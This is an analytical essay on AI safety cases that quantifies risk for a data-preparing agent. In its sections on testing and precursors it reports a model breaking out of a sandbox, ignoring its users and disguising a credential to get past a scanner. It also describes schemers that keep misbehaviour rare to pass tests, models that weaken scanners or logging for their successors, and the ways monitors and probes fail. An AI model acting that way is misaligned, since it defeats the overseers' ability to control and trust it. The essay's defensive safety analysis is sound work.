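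The formula leaves out an agent in which an outsider planted a backdoor during training. Such an agent could corrupt datasets even if it had no ability to scheme. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest three possible answers: strict security around the agent's training data, evidence that the agent couldn't do the harm even after malicious fine-tuning, or oversight that would catch the behaviour whatever its cause. The data poisoning branch has no separate claim about backdoors, so it depends on the oversight to cover them too.

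### The tree

In the example, the oversight combines automated monitoring, human review and a shutdown procedure. The developer strengthened it over several rounds of testing in which a team tried to defeat it. The tree below follows the paper's outline in simpler words and includes the results of the last round.

- **Claim:** During its one-year lifetime, the deployment is unlikely to lead to data poisoning.
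  - **Supporting claim 1 (control):** The agent is unlikely to be able to poison the datasets it produces.
    - If the agent tries, the oversight will very probably catch it.
      - In the tests, attacks succeeded at most 0.75% of the time.
      - The tests were close enough to the real deployment.
        - The simulated attacks were close enough to those of a real misaligned agent.
          - The attacks that the testers designed were as capable as a real misaligned agent's.
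          - The testers did not overlook a much better way of poisoning the data.
          - The agent will not become much more capable during the deployment.
        - The oversight will work as well in use as it did in the tests.
          - The monitors will perform equally well on a real misaligned agent.
          - The monitoring, human review and shutdown process will stay consistent and effective.
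    - If the oversight catches the agent, the company will shut it down at once and investigate every dataset it has produced.
  - **Supporting claim 2 (alignment):** The agent is unlikely to try to poison a dataset.
    - Tests will expose a misaligned agent before it can misbehave in deployment.
      - A misaligned agent would probably either misbehave in the tests or reason about pretending to be aligned.
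        - The test situations cover most kinds of opportunity that would attract a misaligned agent.
        - They seem to offer much better opportunities than the real job does.
      - The developer will always notice such behaviour or reasoning in the tests.
        - Automated monitoring and human review will catch all the misbehaviour.
        - Probes that read the model's internal activity will catch all the reasoning about pretending.
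      - The agent's alignment will stay the same throughout the deployment.
    - In the tests, the agent misbehaved or reasoned about pretending at most 0.1% of the time.

Thirteen statements have nothing below them. Two are measurement results, and the other eleven are assumptions that a full case would have to support. Balesni and colleagues say that how to support them is in many cases still an open research problem.

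It is hard, for example, to show that the testers' attacks were as good as a real agent's. Testers can learn from failed attempts, while a real agent would probably not get a second chance. They may also know the company's security procedures and have tools that the agent lacks. Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that these advantages are enough, particularly against a very capable agent. Testers who own shares in the company may also prefer not to delay its product. Balesni and colleagues suggest paying testers for the flaws they find and including outsiders in the team.

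The outline does not state how the two supporting claims combine. In principle, either could be enough, because the agent will poison the data only if it both can and tries to. But the paper treats the alignment claim as additional support that could not support a safety case on its own, so the control claim has to be strong enough without it. A side-claim should state this explicitly. Otherwise, a reviewer might accept a weak argument for each claim because the other is there as well.

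### How the example reaches 0.75%

The automated monitoring misses 1% of attacks. Human reviewers see the other 99% and wrongly pass 0.5% of them as harmless, which adds 0.495% of all attacks. In total, 1.495% go undetected. The agent fails to carry out half of these correctly, so about 0.75% of all attempted attacks succeed, or about 750 in every 100,000.

| Outcome | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
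| The monitoring misses the attack | 1,000 |
| The monitoring flags the attack, but reviewers pass it as harmless | 495 |
| Total undetected | 1,495 |
| Undetected and successful | about 748 |
| Caught | 98,505 |

The last halving is the weakest step because it applies the agent's 50% success rate without oversight to the attacks that escape detection, which may not be typical. An attack may escape because the agent planned it carefully, and a carefully planned attack is also more likely to work. If every undetected attack succeeded, the overall rate would be 1.495%, twice the paper's figure. A developer could settle this by counting how many undetected attacks in its tests succeeded.

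The tree also gives the success rate as "at most" 0.75%, although the rate measured in the tests was "approximately" 0.75%. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts, so a reader can't work out how far the true rate might exceed the measured one. A developer would need about 400 simulated attacks with no successes to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.75%, and more if any succeeded.

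Human reviewers may miss more attacks in real use than in tests. Reviewers who know they are being tested expect attacks, but in real use they may see only harmless datasets for months. Balesni and colleagues warn that people become less vigilant during long quiet periods and recommend regular simulated attacks to keep them alert. If the reviewers' miss rate rose from 0.5% to 5%, the share of undetected attacks would rise from 1.495% to 5.95%, and the estimated success rate would be about 3%.

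### Why immediate shutdown matters

The 0.75% figure applies to one attempt. An agent that keeps trying may pose a different risk, depending on what happens when the company catches it.

With immediate shutdown, an attempt can end in three ways. It succeeds with a probability of about 0.75%, the company catches it with a probability of about 98.5%, or it fails unnoticed with a probability of about 0.75%. The agent can try again only after an unnoticed failure, which is rare. The chance that it ever succeeds before the company catches it is therefore

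0.7475 ÷ (0.7475 + 98.505) ≈ 0.75%

The result barely changes however many datasets the agent handles, because almost every agent that starts attacking loses its access after the first attempt.

Without shutdown, the company might discard each bad dataset and let the agent continue. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would then be

1 − (1 − 0.0075)^100 ≈ 53%

The monitors and reviewers are equally accurate in both calculations. Real attempts would not be fully independent. If the agent kept using a method that the monitors always detect, repeating it would not help. An agent that varied its methods, however, might find one that works.

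A delay between detection and shutdown has a similar effect. If the agent can make ten independent attempts before a reviewer reads the first alert, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 7%. If 20 copies working in parallel each attack once before anyone can react, the chance is about 14%. "Immediately" therefore needs a time limit, and the shutdown procedure has to stop every copy of the agent. Restarting the agent after a superficial repair would also begin a new series of attempts.

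The company must also recognise that an attack is deliberate. Staff who mistake a corrupted dataset for an ordinary error will probably fix it and carry on. Balesni and colleagues point out that some forms of oversight replace suspicious work without anyone investigating it, so many sabotage attempts could go unnoticed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, thezvi raises a similar doubt about the company's argument that a model would have to think about sabotage so much that monitoring would catch it at least once.

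Because delivered datasets stay in use after a shutdown, the tree also requires an investigation of all of them. The company can do this only if it knows which datasets the agent produced and which models trained on them. Forethought proposes that companies keep tamper-proof records of all training data, partly to help them audit finished models. But good records don't guarantee that investigators will recognise the poison, as the experiments by Draganov and colleagues show. It may be safer to withdraw every affected model and retrain it on data from another source.

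### What one failure in 1,000 tests supports

The second supporting claim rests on 1,000 realistic test situations, known as honeypots, that each seem to offer the agent something a misaligned system would want, such as more resources or less oversight. The agent acts safely and honestly in 99.9% of them, or all but one. This result is the tree's evidence that the rate of misbehaviour, or of reasoning about pretending to be aligned, is at most 0.1%.

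One failure in 1,000 tests gives an estimate of 0.1%, but the true rate could easily be higher. If it were 0.47%, 1,000 tests would still produce no more than one failure about 5% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore close to 0.5%, nearly five times the figure in the tree. Even with no failures, the bound would have been about 0.3%. To support "at most 0.1%" at this level of confidence, the developer would need about 3,000 tests with no failures or about 4,700 with one.

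More tests would narrow this range, but they would still give a rate of misbehaviour per opportunity, whereas the formula's second factor is the chance that the agent will scheme at any time in its life. That chance also depends on how many opportunities the agent will have. If an agent had an independent 0.1% chance of misbehaving at each of 1,000 real opportunities, the chance of at least one incident would be about 63%.

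An agent might also deliberately keep its misbehavior rare. Balesni and colleagues describe a system that takes only about 1 in 10,000 of its good opportunities to misbehave, in order to get through testing. It would have about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 tests without a failure. Over 50,000 real opportunities, it would misbehave about five times on average, and almost certainly at least once. Its rate of 0.01% is well within the limit of 0.1%, so the limit could be accurate and still fail to support the claim that the agent is unlikely to try.

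The single failure also needs an explanation, but the paper does not describe what the agent did. The result may be harmless if the agent misread an instruction. But if it tried to switch off its monitoring, the developer has found the misalignment the tests were meant to detect, and averaging the incident with 999 successes makes no sense. According to the tree, these tests should expose a misaligned agent before deployment, so a developer who relies on them for that has to investigate every failure.

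An agent could also behave well because it recognises a test, or because it thinks the opportunity isn't worth the risk. The developer uses internal probes to look for signs that the agent is only pretending to be aligned. The probes first raise an alarm on 0.5% of the inputs. The developer finds that the prompts mention pretending to be aligned, rewrites them and gets no more alarms. The original wording could reasonably explain the alarms, but changing it might also have removed whatever prompted the agent to pretend. The developer could check by giving both versions of the prompts to a model deliberately trained to pretend, and seeing whether the probes still detect it.

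### One kind of probe in both supports

The test results don't justify multiplying the figures from the two supports, even if one accepts 0.1% as the chance that the agent tries. Multiplying that by a 0.75% chance of succeeding would give a risk of 0.00075%, or about 1 in 133,000.

The formula multiplies probabilities, the last of which is the chance of harm given that the agent schemes. An agent that schemes after passing the honeypot tests has already evaded the probes that should have exposed it. Oversight during deployment also relies partly on internal probes. The deployment probes are meant to detect harmful actions and the test probes are meant to detect pretence, so they need not fail together. But both rely on the assumption that a real schemer's internal activity will resemble the examples researchers used to build and check them. If that assumption is wrong, an agent that passes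 the tests is also more likely than average to escape the monitoring, and the figure of 0.75% may be much too low for schemers that pass the tests.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that neither kind of probe works on a real schemer. Suppose also that, in that case, the agent has a 10% chance of trying to poison a dataset and a 10% chance of succeeding if it tries. This possibility alone contributes a risk of

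0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0005

or 1 in 2,000, which is nearly 70 times the result of the simple multiplication. The numbers are invented, but they show how a fairly unlikely shared failure can account for almost all the risk.

This possibility is serious because, as Balesni and colleagues noted in 2024, nobody had yet validated probes in the way their example requires. A developer could reduce the dependence on probes by leaving them out of one of the supports, or by measuring how well the rest of the oversight performs when the probes fail. That measurement would give a figure for the control claim that did not depend on the probes. If the figure were still acceptable, the alignment evidence would be a useful addition.

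### Tests and real use

Both supports also assume that the tests resemble the deployment. Such an assumption can be wrong, as when OpenAI described in July 2026 a long-running model that had failed in internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had missed.

In one incident, the model was trying to train a small language model in as few steps as possible for a public competition. Its users told it to post the results only to the company's internal chat, but the competition's instructions asked for a public submission, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox should have blocked outside access, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it and published the work. Earlier models had stopped at such obstacles.

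Balesni and colleagues' agent also works in a sandbox without unrestricted internet access, and the payment attack in their tests relies on this limit. An agent that could get out might have much better ways to poison data or profit from it, which would contradict the assumption that the testers overlooked no such ways. Shorter tests, or tests with a less persistent model, might not have revealed this.

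In another incident, the model tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a login credential to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step in a long task can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. A dataset can go wrong in the same way if the agent builds it through hundreds of small edits and the monitors judge each edit separately.

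The incidents are not evidence of scheming. In the second, the model told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was getting round the scanner. Monitoring a model's reasoning has a good chance of catching such behaviour, but less chance if the agent hides its intentions. The incidents do weaken the assumption that tests before deployment cover the important ways an agent can misbehave. If tests can miss behaviour that a model doesn't try to hide, they may well miss hidden behaviour too.

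Besides pausing access and writing new tests, OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added monitoring that follows a whole task and can interrupt it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards over several weeks. This is good evidence that OpenAI had dealt with the problems it knew about, but weaker evidence about new ones, because the replays came from past incidents and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in them.

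This is a reason to start the data-preparing agent on a few unimportant datasets and hold them back until reviewers have finished their checks. A pause works best if nothing harmful has left the company by then. OpenAI quickly closed the model's public submission, but several competitors had already seen it and used its method, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. That method was a harmless improvement, but a poisoned dataset could have spread the same way.

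## From acceptable parts to an acceptable whole

Even if every assumption in the data poisoning branch were true, the branch would settle only one threat. To reach the top claim, the developer has to draw a conclusion about all the threats together. Balesni and colleagues do this with three premises:

1. The developer divides the potential risks of using the agent internally into distinct threat models.
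2. For each threat model it has identified, the developer shows that the risk is acceptable.
3. If no identified risk is unacceptable, then the overall risk is acceptable.

The outline develops premise 2 only for data poisoning and leaves premise 3 as an assumption. The top claim follows from the premises, but only because premise 3 states the disputed inference as a conditional, so any doubt about that inference is a doubt about premise 3.

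Logic alone does not guarantee premise 3. If a lift can carry 600 kg and no passenger may weigh more than 100 kg, ten passengers of 90 kg each meet the individual limit but together overload the lift by 300 kg. Some properties do carry over from the parts to the whole. If no passenger has a knife, there is no knife among the passengers. Having no chance of causing harm carries over in the same way, but having an acceptably small chance of causing harm may not, because small chances, like weights, can add up to more than the acceptable limit.

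Because the premise moves from identified risks to overall risk, it also assumes that the developer has identified every risk that matters and that individually acceptable risks have an acceptable total. *Safety case template for frontier AI* states both assumptions in a side-claim, where a reviewer can challenge them. In a simpler illustration of decomposition in the same paper, however, Goemans and colleagues presume in a footnote that the total is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby set the strictest condition in their 2020 paper, where a step that goes through a list of hazards is deductive only if there is evidence that the list is complete and that the claim "distributes over its elements", meaning that it holds for the whole list if it holds for each item.

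### Adding up the chances

If each threat has a known chance of causing harm within a year, probability theory limits the chance that at least one of them does:

P(at least one harm) ≤ P(harm 1) + P(harm 2) + … + P(harm *n*)

This is called the union bound. The sum counts a year with two harms twice, so it can be too high but never too low. It holds whether or not the threats are independent. If they are independent, the exact figure is

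P(at least one harm) = 1 − (1 − P(harm 1)) × (1 − P(harm 2)) × … × (1 − P(harm *n*))

If ten threats each have a 0.75% chance of causing harm in a given year, those chances add up to 7.5%. If the threats are independent, the chance of at least one harm is about 7.25%. With an overall limit of 1%, each threat would be within the limit on its own, but the total would be about seven times the limit. Even two such threats would exceed the limit unless at least two-thirds of the years with one harm also had the other.

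In the agent example, however, 0.75% is the success rate of an attempted attack, not a yearly risk. If there is a 10% chance that the agent attempts each kind of attack in a given year, the ten threats together contribute at most 0.75% a year, which is within the limit. Whether the ten test results are good enough therefore depends on how likely the agent is to attempt an attack, which tests of the safeguards don't measure.

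### A risk budget

A developer can also start from the overall limit and give each threat model a share of it, so that the shares add up to no more than the limit. In each branch of the safety case, the developer then has to show that the risk is within its share, which is more definite than showing that the risk is "acceptable".

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying AI systems, does this for a car's automatic emergency braking. It divides a limit of one failure in a billion hours of operation among the ways the vision system can fail, and weights each failure mode by how often the car will encounter the condition that causes it. A condition that occurs once in 1,000 hours can have a failure rate per encounter 1,000 times as high as one that occurs every hour and still use the same share of the limit.

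The following budget is for the data-preparing agent, with an overall limit of 1% a year. The figures are invented.

| Threat | Share of the yearly limit |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 0.20% |
| The agent copies its weights or steals credentials | 0.15% |
| Sabotage of safety research | 0.15% |
| Misuse by an employee | 0.10% |
| Mistakes without bad intent | 0.10% |
| Combinations of the threats above | 0.10% |
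| Threats nobody has listed | 0.20% |
| **Total** | **1.00%** |

The budget determines how strong the alignment evidence has to be. With a share of 0.20% and a success rate of 0.75% for the data poisoning branch, the developer has to show that the chance of the agent ever attacking is below about 27%. That is a fairly modest claim. If tired reviewers let the success rate rise to 3%, that chance would have to be below about 7%, which is much harder to show for a model that might be hiding its goals.

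The share for unlisted threats is the hardest to support. Past experience helps little, because 50 years of comparable deployments without an unlisted harm would show only that the yearly chance is below about 6%, at 95% confidence. Supporting 0.20% would take about 1,500 such years. The developer has to argue instead that limiting the agent's permissions and holding datasets back for checks would contain most threats, whatever they were.

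The company should not use up this reserve as it discovers new threats. Suppose that in the fourth month the staff discover that the agent can get out of its sandbox, and they put the risk at 0.15%. Moving 0.15% from the reserve to a new branch would keep the total at 1%, but it would leave only 0.05% for unlisted threats just after the company had learned that its list was incomplete. It would be more sensible to restore the reserve by reducing some other risk, or to pause the agent.

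An estimate can also be wrong, so it should be lower than the share by some margin. *CENTRY* (2026), a mathematical model for monitoring AI risk over time, includes such a margin. It sets a limit for each of three components of the risk and divides the permitted chance of exceeding any of these limits equally among the components and the time steps. If that chance is 3% over ten steps, each component gets 0.1% at each step. The estimated chance that a component exceeds its limit must be below 0.1% by at least the possible error of the estimate. *CENTRY* also adds a term for interactions between the components, so the guaranteed limit for the whole is the sum of the components' limits plus this term. This requires knowing how large the interactions can be, which may be the least certain number in the calculation for a new kind of AI agent.

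A budget requires developers to put numbers on the risks they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) asks for a maximum acceptable risk in each domain, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity. It notes that a framework may only imply its tolerance, for example by describing a dangerous capability that could lead to millions of deaths.

### Thresholds in words

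Many safety cases have no such numbers, only words like "low". These words can't be added together, and people understand them differently. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recall in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that conflicting readings of "fair chance" contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion.

They offer a partial solution by classifying the doubts that remain at the end of a safety case. A doubt is "significant" if its risk alone is above the threshold for concern, and the developer must then remove or reduce it. It is "minor" if its risk is below the threshold but many doubts like it might exceed the threshold together. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks code might be tolerable, but a hundred might not. A group of minor doubts is "manageable" if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold, and doubts are "negligible"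 if even many of them together would not matter. Only manageable and negligible doubts should remain at the final assessment.

Threat models can be sorted in the same way. Before counting the minor threats, the developer would set a limit on their number and explain why that many are tolerable together. This is crude, but it prevents the total risk from growing unnoticed as the list gets longer.

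Another solution is to compare the deployment with an earlier one. If no threat is more likely than it was then, and there are no new threats or interactions, the total risk is no higher either. The same inference fails for acceptability, because risks that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable in total. The argument therefore still needs a reason to think that the earlier deployment was acceptable overall.

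Where neither approach works, somebody has to judge the total risk directly. Ziosi and colleagues list methods from other industries, ranging from weighted sums to models of how risks depend on one another. One established principle, "globally at least equivalent", allows one risk to increase if others fall by at least as much. According to CSET, the EU's Code of Practice requires an acceptable level for every identified risk, which stops a company from offsetting a serious cyber risk with improvements in biosecurity. That rule does not limit how many barely acceptable risks a model may have, so the Code's separate requirement to judge the overall risk is essential.

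### Four kinds of decomposition

Sub-claims can strengthen one another or merely cover different ground, depending on why the author split the claim. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish four main kinds of decomposition, each with its own way of combining confidence (how sure one may be that a claim is true).

| Kind | Relation between the sub-claims | Example | Combined confidence |
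|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | They support the same claim with different evidence | Testing and code analysis both indicate that a program has no unreachable code | Doubts multiply if they are independent: 5% and 10% leave 0.5% |
| Partitioned | Each covers a separate part of the problem | A system's different hazards | Average, weighted by each part's share of the concern |
| Containment | One covers only concerns that another already covers | A second test repeats part of the first | That of the broader sub-claim |
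| Cumulative | Each depends on the success of the one before | Detect an attack, revise the safety case, take the system offline | Multiplies along the chain: 48%, 81% and 56% give about 22% |

A list of threat models is a partitioned decomposition. Evidence that the agent can't poison data doesn't help show that it can't copy its weights, so good evidence in one branch can't make up for poor evidence in another. But within the data poisoning branch, the control and alignment claims are meant to be a diversity argument, and the sequence of detection, shutdown and investigation is cumulative.

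The weighted average in the table applies to confidence, not to risk. If ten threats each carry a risk of 0.75%, their average is also 0.75%, and someone relying on that average might conclude that the deployment was within a 1% limit.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that two hazards need at least three parts: one for each hazard alone and one for both together. The last part can also cover everything else. With ten threats there are 45 pairs and more than 1,000 combinations in all, so nobody can write a branch for each. An author has to look for the combinations most likely to matter and put the rest in a common branch, like the budget's line for combinations.

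### Threats with a common cause

The union bound holds even when threats share a cause, provided that the probability estimate for each threat is right. A shared cause is dangerous because it can make many of these estimates wrong at once.

Suppose a developer estimates the risk from each of ten threats at 0.1% a year, for a total of at most 1%. Every estimate assumes that the same monitoring system works. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the monitoring has a serious flaw, and that each threat would then have a 10% chance of causing harm. The true risk from each threat is then about 0.6%, and the chance of at least one harm is about 4.2%, more than four times the 1% maximum. If the flaw exists, there is also about a 26% chance of two or more harms in the same year, when the developer's staff may be able to deal with only one.

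The developer can correct for this by giving the shared cause its own line in the budget. In this example, a flaw in the monitoring would lead to at least one harm about 65% of the time, so that line alone would need a share of about 3.3%. A reviewer could then see that the developer has to improve the monitoring or add a safeguard that doesn't depend on it, which would be much harder to notice from a footnote in each of ten separate branches.

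Shared causes of failure are common in AI deployments. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists more strongly correlated failures among the ways AI systems differ from human employees. A thousand copies of one model have largely the same weaknesses, unlike a thousand employees.

### Threats that enable other threats

The same review separates precursor pathways, in which a model now in use weakens a company's defences, from harm-materialisation pathways, in which a model directly causes severe harm. A precursor can make any harm-materialisation pathway more likely and more severe.

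In one of the reviewers' examples, a misaligned model helps maintain the company's security tools. It changes a pattern in a code scanner so that the scanner skips certain files, or it slightly loosens the scoring of a safety test. Colleagues approve the change because they trust the model's work. Months later, a more capable successor passes the weakened test and goes into use. In another example, a model adds an exception to the logging rules of the company's cloud servers, which leaves an area where later models can act unrecorded. The reviewers thought these pathways had low to moderate plausibility, but that the risk was growing as models wrote and reviewed more of the relevant code.

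A branch about precursors can look harmless if its author counts only direct damage, since a scanner that skips some files injures nobody. Suppose a direct attack has a 0.1% chance of success with the defences intact and 5% with them weakened, and the chance that an earlier model has weakened them is 10%. The overall chance of a successful attack is then

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 5% = 0.59%

or nearly six times the figure for intact defences. The developer should charge the increase of 0.49 percentage points to the precursor branch, even though a different model would do the damage. Otherwise, the increase may appear in neither safety case. The case for the first model covers only what happens during its own deployment, and the case for its successor relies on the scanner and the safety test.

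Combining two systems can also create a risk that neither has alone. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes this as unsafe combinations of safe components. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists system safety analysis as a method for finding such risks. This method examines how hazards arise from interactions between subsystems, people and their surroundings, as well as from the failure of single parts. A safety case that uses it still needs a claim for the result to support.

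### Harm that takes many bad actions

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical AI company that uses two copies of a model for research. One copy, the "oracle", discusses ideas with researchers but cannot run code. The other, the "agent", carries out research in a datacentre with no outside connection. The safety case has an argument for each copy and a side-claim that using them together does not increase the risk, for instance by allowing them to coordinate secretly.

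The developer trains the model through debate. Two AI players argue about the answer to a question, a simulated human judge decides between them, and training rewards the players accordingly. If the rules are right, honesty is the best strategy. Training continues during deployment. At best, this keeps the share of wrong or misaligned outputs below a small threshold, so the developer also has to show that the deployment can tolerate the remaining errors. Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques can't yet support a strong version of the argument, partly because nobody knows how to make sure that a model isn't avoiding certain strategies to keep training from reinforcing them.

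The safety case divides the agent's threats by how the agent could affect the outside world. It could send out false research, hide malicious code in what it sends, or escape from the datacentre. This division is easier to defend as complete than a brainstormed list, because any missing threat would need another route from the datacentre to the outside world.

The sketch then considers sabotage of research. It assumes that effective sabotage requires at least *Z* bad actions, such as faking data or running misleading experiments. The agent works for a fixed period of perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper. The company checks the paper through repeated debates, then resets the datacentre. The developer must show that the agent is very unlikely to take *Z* bad actions in one period.

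Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 1,000 actions per period, that 0.1% of them are bad, and that sabotage requires 10 bad actions in one period. The agent then averages one bad action per period. If errors are independent, the chance of 10 or more in one period is about 1 in 9 million. Over 20 periods, the chance of sabotage is at most about 2 in a million, by the union bound.

That total is correct only if the bad actions in one period can't build on those in another. If they can, the agent has 20,000 actions in which to complete its 10, and about a 99.5% chance of succeeding. Each period looks almost perfectly safe, but adding up the separate risks understates the total by a factor of several hundred thousand. Buhl and colleagues therefore require isolation between periods. They say it could fail if the agent interferes with the reset, or if it coordinates with its later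 runs without any communication, which could happen because they all come from the same underlying model. They also worry about papers that contain no false statements but are slightly misleading, and whose effects build up over a long time.

Independence of errors matters just as much within a period. An agent that behaved perfectly in nine periods and took 10 bad actions in the tenth would also have an average error rate of 0.1%. Without independence, the average shows only that the chance of 10 bad actions in a given period is at most 10%. For a model that might be scheming, 10% is the relevant figure unless the developer can show that the error rate stays low in every period.

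### Harms of different size and many deployments

The union bound gives an upper limit on the chance of at least one harm, but it treats a stolen payment the same as a pandemic. Expected losses account for the size of each harm, and they too can be added whether or not the threats are independent. A 0.5% chance of losing $20 million has an expected loss of $100,000, while a 0.01% chance of losing $10 billion has an expected loss of $1 million. The second threat adds ten times as much to the total expected loss, even though it is 50 times less likely.

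Adding risks together works only for harms that share a unit. Ziosi and colleagues note that frontier AI risks include financial damage, deaths, loss of public trust and violations of rights, which may have no common scale. Feakins and colleagues also observe that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. Any probability above zero would then outweigh everything else in the sum. They suggest avoiding this by reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. That gives the developer a way to address the catastrophic risk, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable alongside the others.

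Separate budgets for different levels of severity seem more useful. A company might allow a yearly chance of 1% for losses above $10 million and 0.001% for events with more than 1,000 deaths. A threat that could cause either would need a share of both budgets, and the company would not have to decide how much financial loss is equivalent to one death.

Limiting the risk from one deployment also does little to limit the total when there are many. If a company runs 50 deployments, each with an independent 1% yearly chance of serious harm, the chance of at least one such harm is about 39%. To keep its total at 1%, the company would have to limit each deployment to about 0.02%. The same reasoning applies across companies, but no single developer can set limits for its competitors. A regulator could, if it knew how many systems were in use and how much risk each one posed.

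### When strict limits on each part are enough

Setting a separate limit for each threat can still be sensible. Specialists can judge the threats they understand without waiting for a model of the whole deployment, and a figure for total risk may look more precise than it is. If each limit is strict enough, the total will be acceptable even though nobody has calculated it. For example, American aviation rules limit the probability of each catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. An aircraft with 100 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at that limit, would have a total risk of no more than one in ten million per flight-hour.

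The rule works if

(number of threats × limit for each) + unlisted threats + interactions ≤ overall limit

If ten listed threats are limited to 0.05% each, together they use at most half of an overall limit of 1%. The other half is left for unlisted threats and interactions. The developer doesn't need exact figures for these, but does need a reason to think they fit within that half.

The number of threats must also be fixed before the limit is applied. Otherwise, an author whose branch has a risk of 2% could split it into four branches of 0.5%, each of which would pass a 0.75% limit, without making anything safer. An author might do this with no intention to cheat, because narrower threats are easier to test. The 2024 cyber template allows 63 combinations of actor, route and target, and at 0.75% each, their risks would add up to about 47%. Under a budget, splitting a branch also splits its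 share, so it doesn't make the limit easier to meet.

A developer must not count the same margin twice. The safety margin that the EU's Code requires already has to cover other things, such as abilities that the tests missed. If these use up the margin in every branch, none is left to allow for the number of branches. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out such margins. Without them, the simple rule has little support.

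In the agent example, the judge accepts a 0.75% risk from data poisoning, but the outline doesn't give the number of other threat models the company has or the risk it would accept for each. With one other threat at the same risk level, an overall limit of 2% would leave 0.5% for everything else. With nine others, the company would need an overall limit of at least 7.5%, or much better evidence that the agent is unlikely to attack.

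## How much confidence a case deserves

A risk budget adds up the branches' risk estimates on the assumption that every branch is right, but a test may have missed something or a side-claim may be false. Risk is how likely harm is if the claims in a safety case are true, while confidence is how likely the claims are to be true. Barrett and colleagues compare the two to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun, and such forecasts have been wrong 1 time in 20, one can have 95% confidence in the forecast. The 95% describes the forecaster's reliability, so it would apply equally to a forecast of a 30% chance of rain.

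### When doubt outweighs the estimated risk

Bloomfield and Rushby combine risk and confidence in a formula:

total risk = confidence × (risk if the case is right) + (1 − confidence) × (risk if the case is wrong)

Suppose a developer is 95% sure of the data poisoning branch, which puts the success rate of an attempted attack at 0.75%. If the branch is wrong, the oversight might be useless, and the agent would succeed about 50% of the time, as it did in the tests without oversight. The total is then

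0.95 × 0.75% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 3.2%

More than three-quarters of this total comes from the 5% chance that the branch is wrong. Even if the oversight stopped every attack in the tests, the total would fall only to 2.5%. Raising confidence in the branch from 95% to 99% would reduce it to about 1.2%, so this developer would gain more by checking assumptions than by improving the monitors. Getting the total below 1% would require about 99.5% confidence.

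The 50% is the hardest figure to estimate because a safety case seldom describes what would happen if it were wrong. The oversight might still partly work despite a mistake in the branch. If the success rate rose only to 5%, the total would be just under 1%. A developer can also reduce the total by adding a safeguard that would still work if the main argument failed, such as holding datasets back for separate checks.

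Another option is to claim less. It is easier to be sure that the probability of $1 billion in damage is below some limit than that a system poses no cyber risk at all. When a decision needs a number, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to put such a limit in the claim itself, because whoever writes the case then has to argue for it explicitly.

Confidence in the reasoning matters even with plenty of test data. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) considers a system that has run for some time without failing. If nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is about 50%. Testing alone would take around 115,000 years to support aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Engineers who are already 95% confident that the software has no critical faults can expect it to run for about ten times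 the tested period without a critical failure. But that prior confidence comes from a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a frontier model.

### How doubt builds up through a tree

The union bound applies to doubts as well as to risks. If a claim needs ten assumptions and each has a 5% chance of being false, confidence that all ten are true could be as low as 50%. The figure is about 60% (0.95^10) if the assumptions are independent, and 95% if they would all fail in the same circumstances.

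| Confidence in each of ten assumptions | Guaranteed confidence in all ten | Confidence if they are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 35% |
| 95% | 50% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 95% |

The control claim in the data poisoning branch rests on six assumptions. Having 95% confidence in each assumption guarantees only 70% confidence that all six hold. Using 70% in the formula above gives a total risk of about 15.5%, roughly 20 times the 0.75% given in that branch.

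Bloomfield and Rushby call the guaranteed figure the "sum of doubts" and the figure for independent assumptions the "product". Under both calculations, every extra claim that carries any doubt lowers the result, so a thorough case scores worse than a sketchy one, and an author can raise the score by deleting part of the argument along with its evidence. In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby added a note to their paper saying they no longer recommended either calculation for general use.

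Their newer method combines confidence according to why the author split the claim, using the four kinds of decomposition described earlier, then multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim. In the earlier example, testing and code analysis gave a combined confidence of 99.5%. If one is only 90% sure that they are different enough to fail independently, the final figure drops to about 89.5%. The control and alignment claims about the data-preparing agent would need a similar side-claim, because both rely on probes.

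### Indefeasible confidence and residual doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby use numbers only as a supplement. Their main standard is indefeasible confidence, a concept they borrow from epistemology. A case meets this standard when its evidence and reasoning are so strong, and its authors have answered objections so thoroughly, that no credible new information would change the decision. Some doubts may remain if the authors have identified them and are confident that these doubts don't affect the decision. The authors can also use the standard to decide when to stop working on the case.

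Assessors begin by checking that every step follows and that the evidence carries enough weight. High confidence in a claim does not by itself mean that the evidence is good. If experts were 90% sure that a model couldn't attack a power grid before they saw a test result, and are still 90% sure afterwards, the test has contributed nothing. One measure of the contribution, named after the economist John Maynard Keynes, is

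log (P(claim given the evidence) ÷ P(claim before the evidence))

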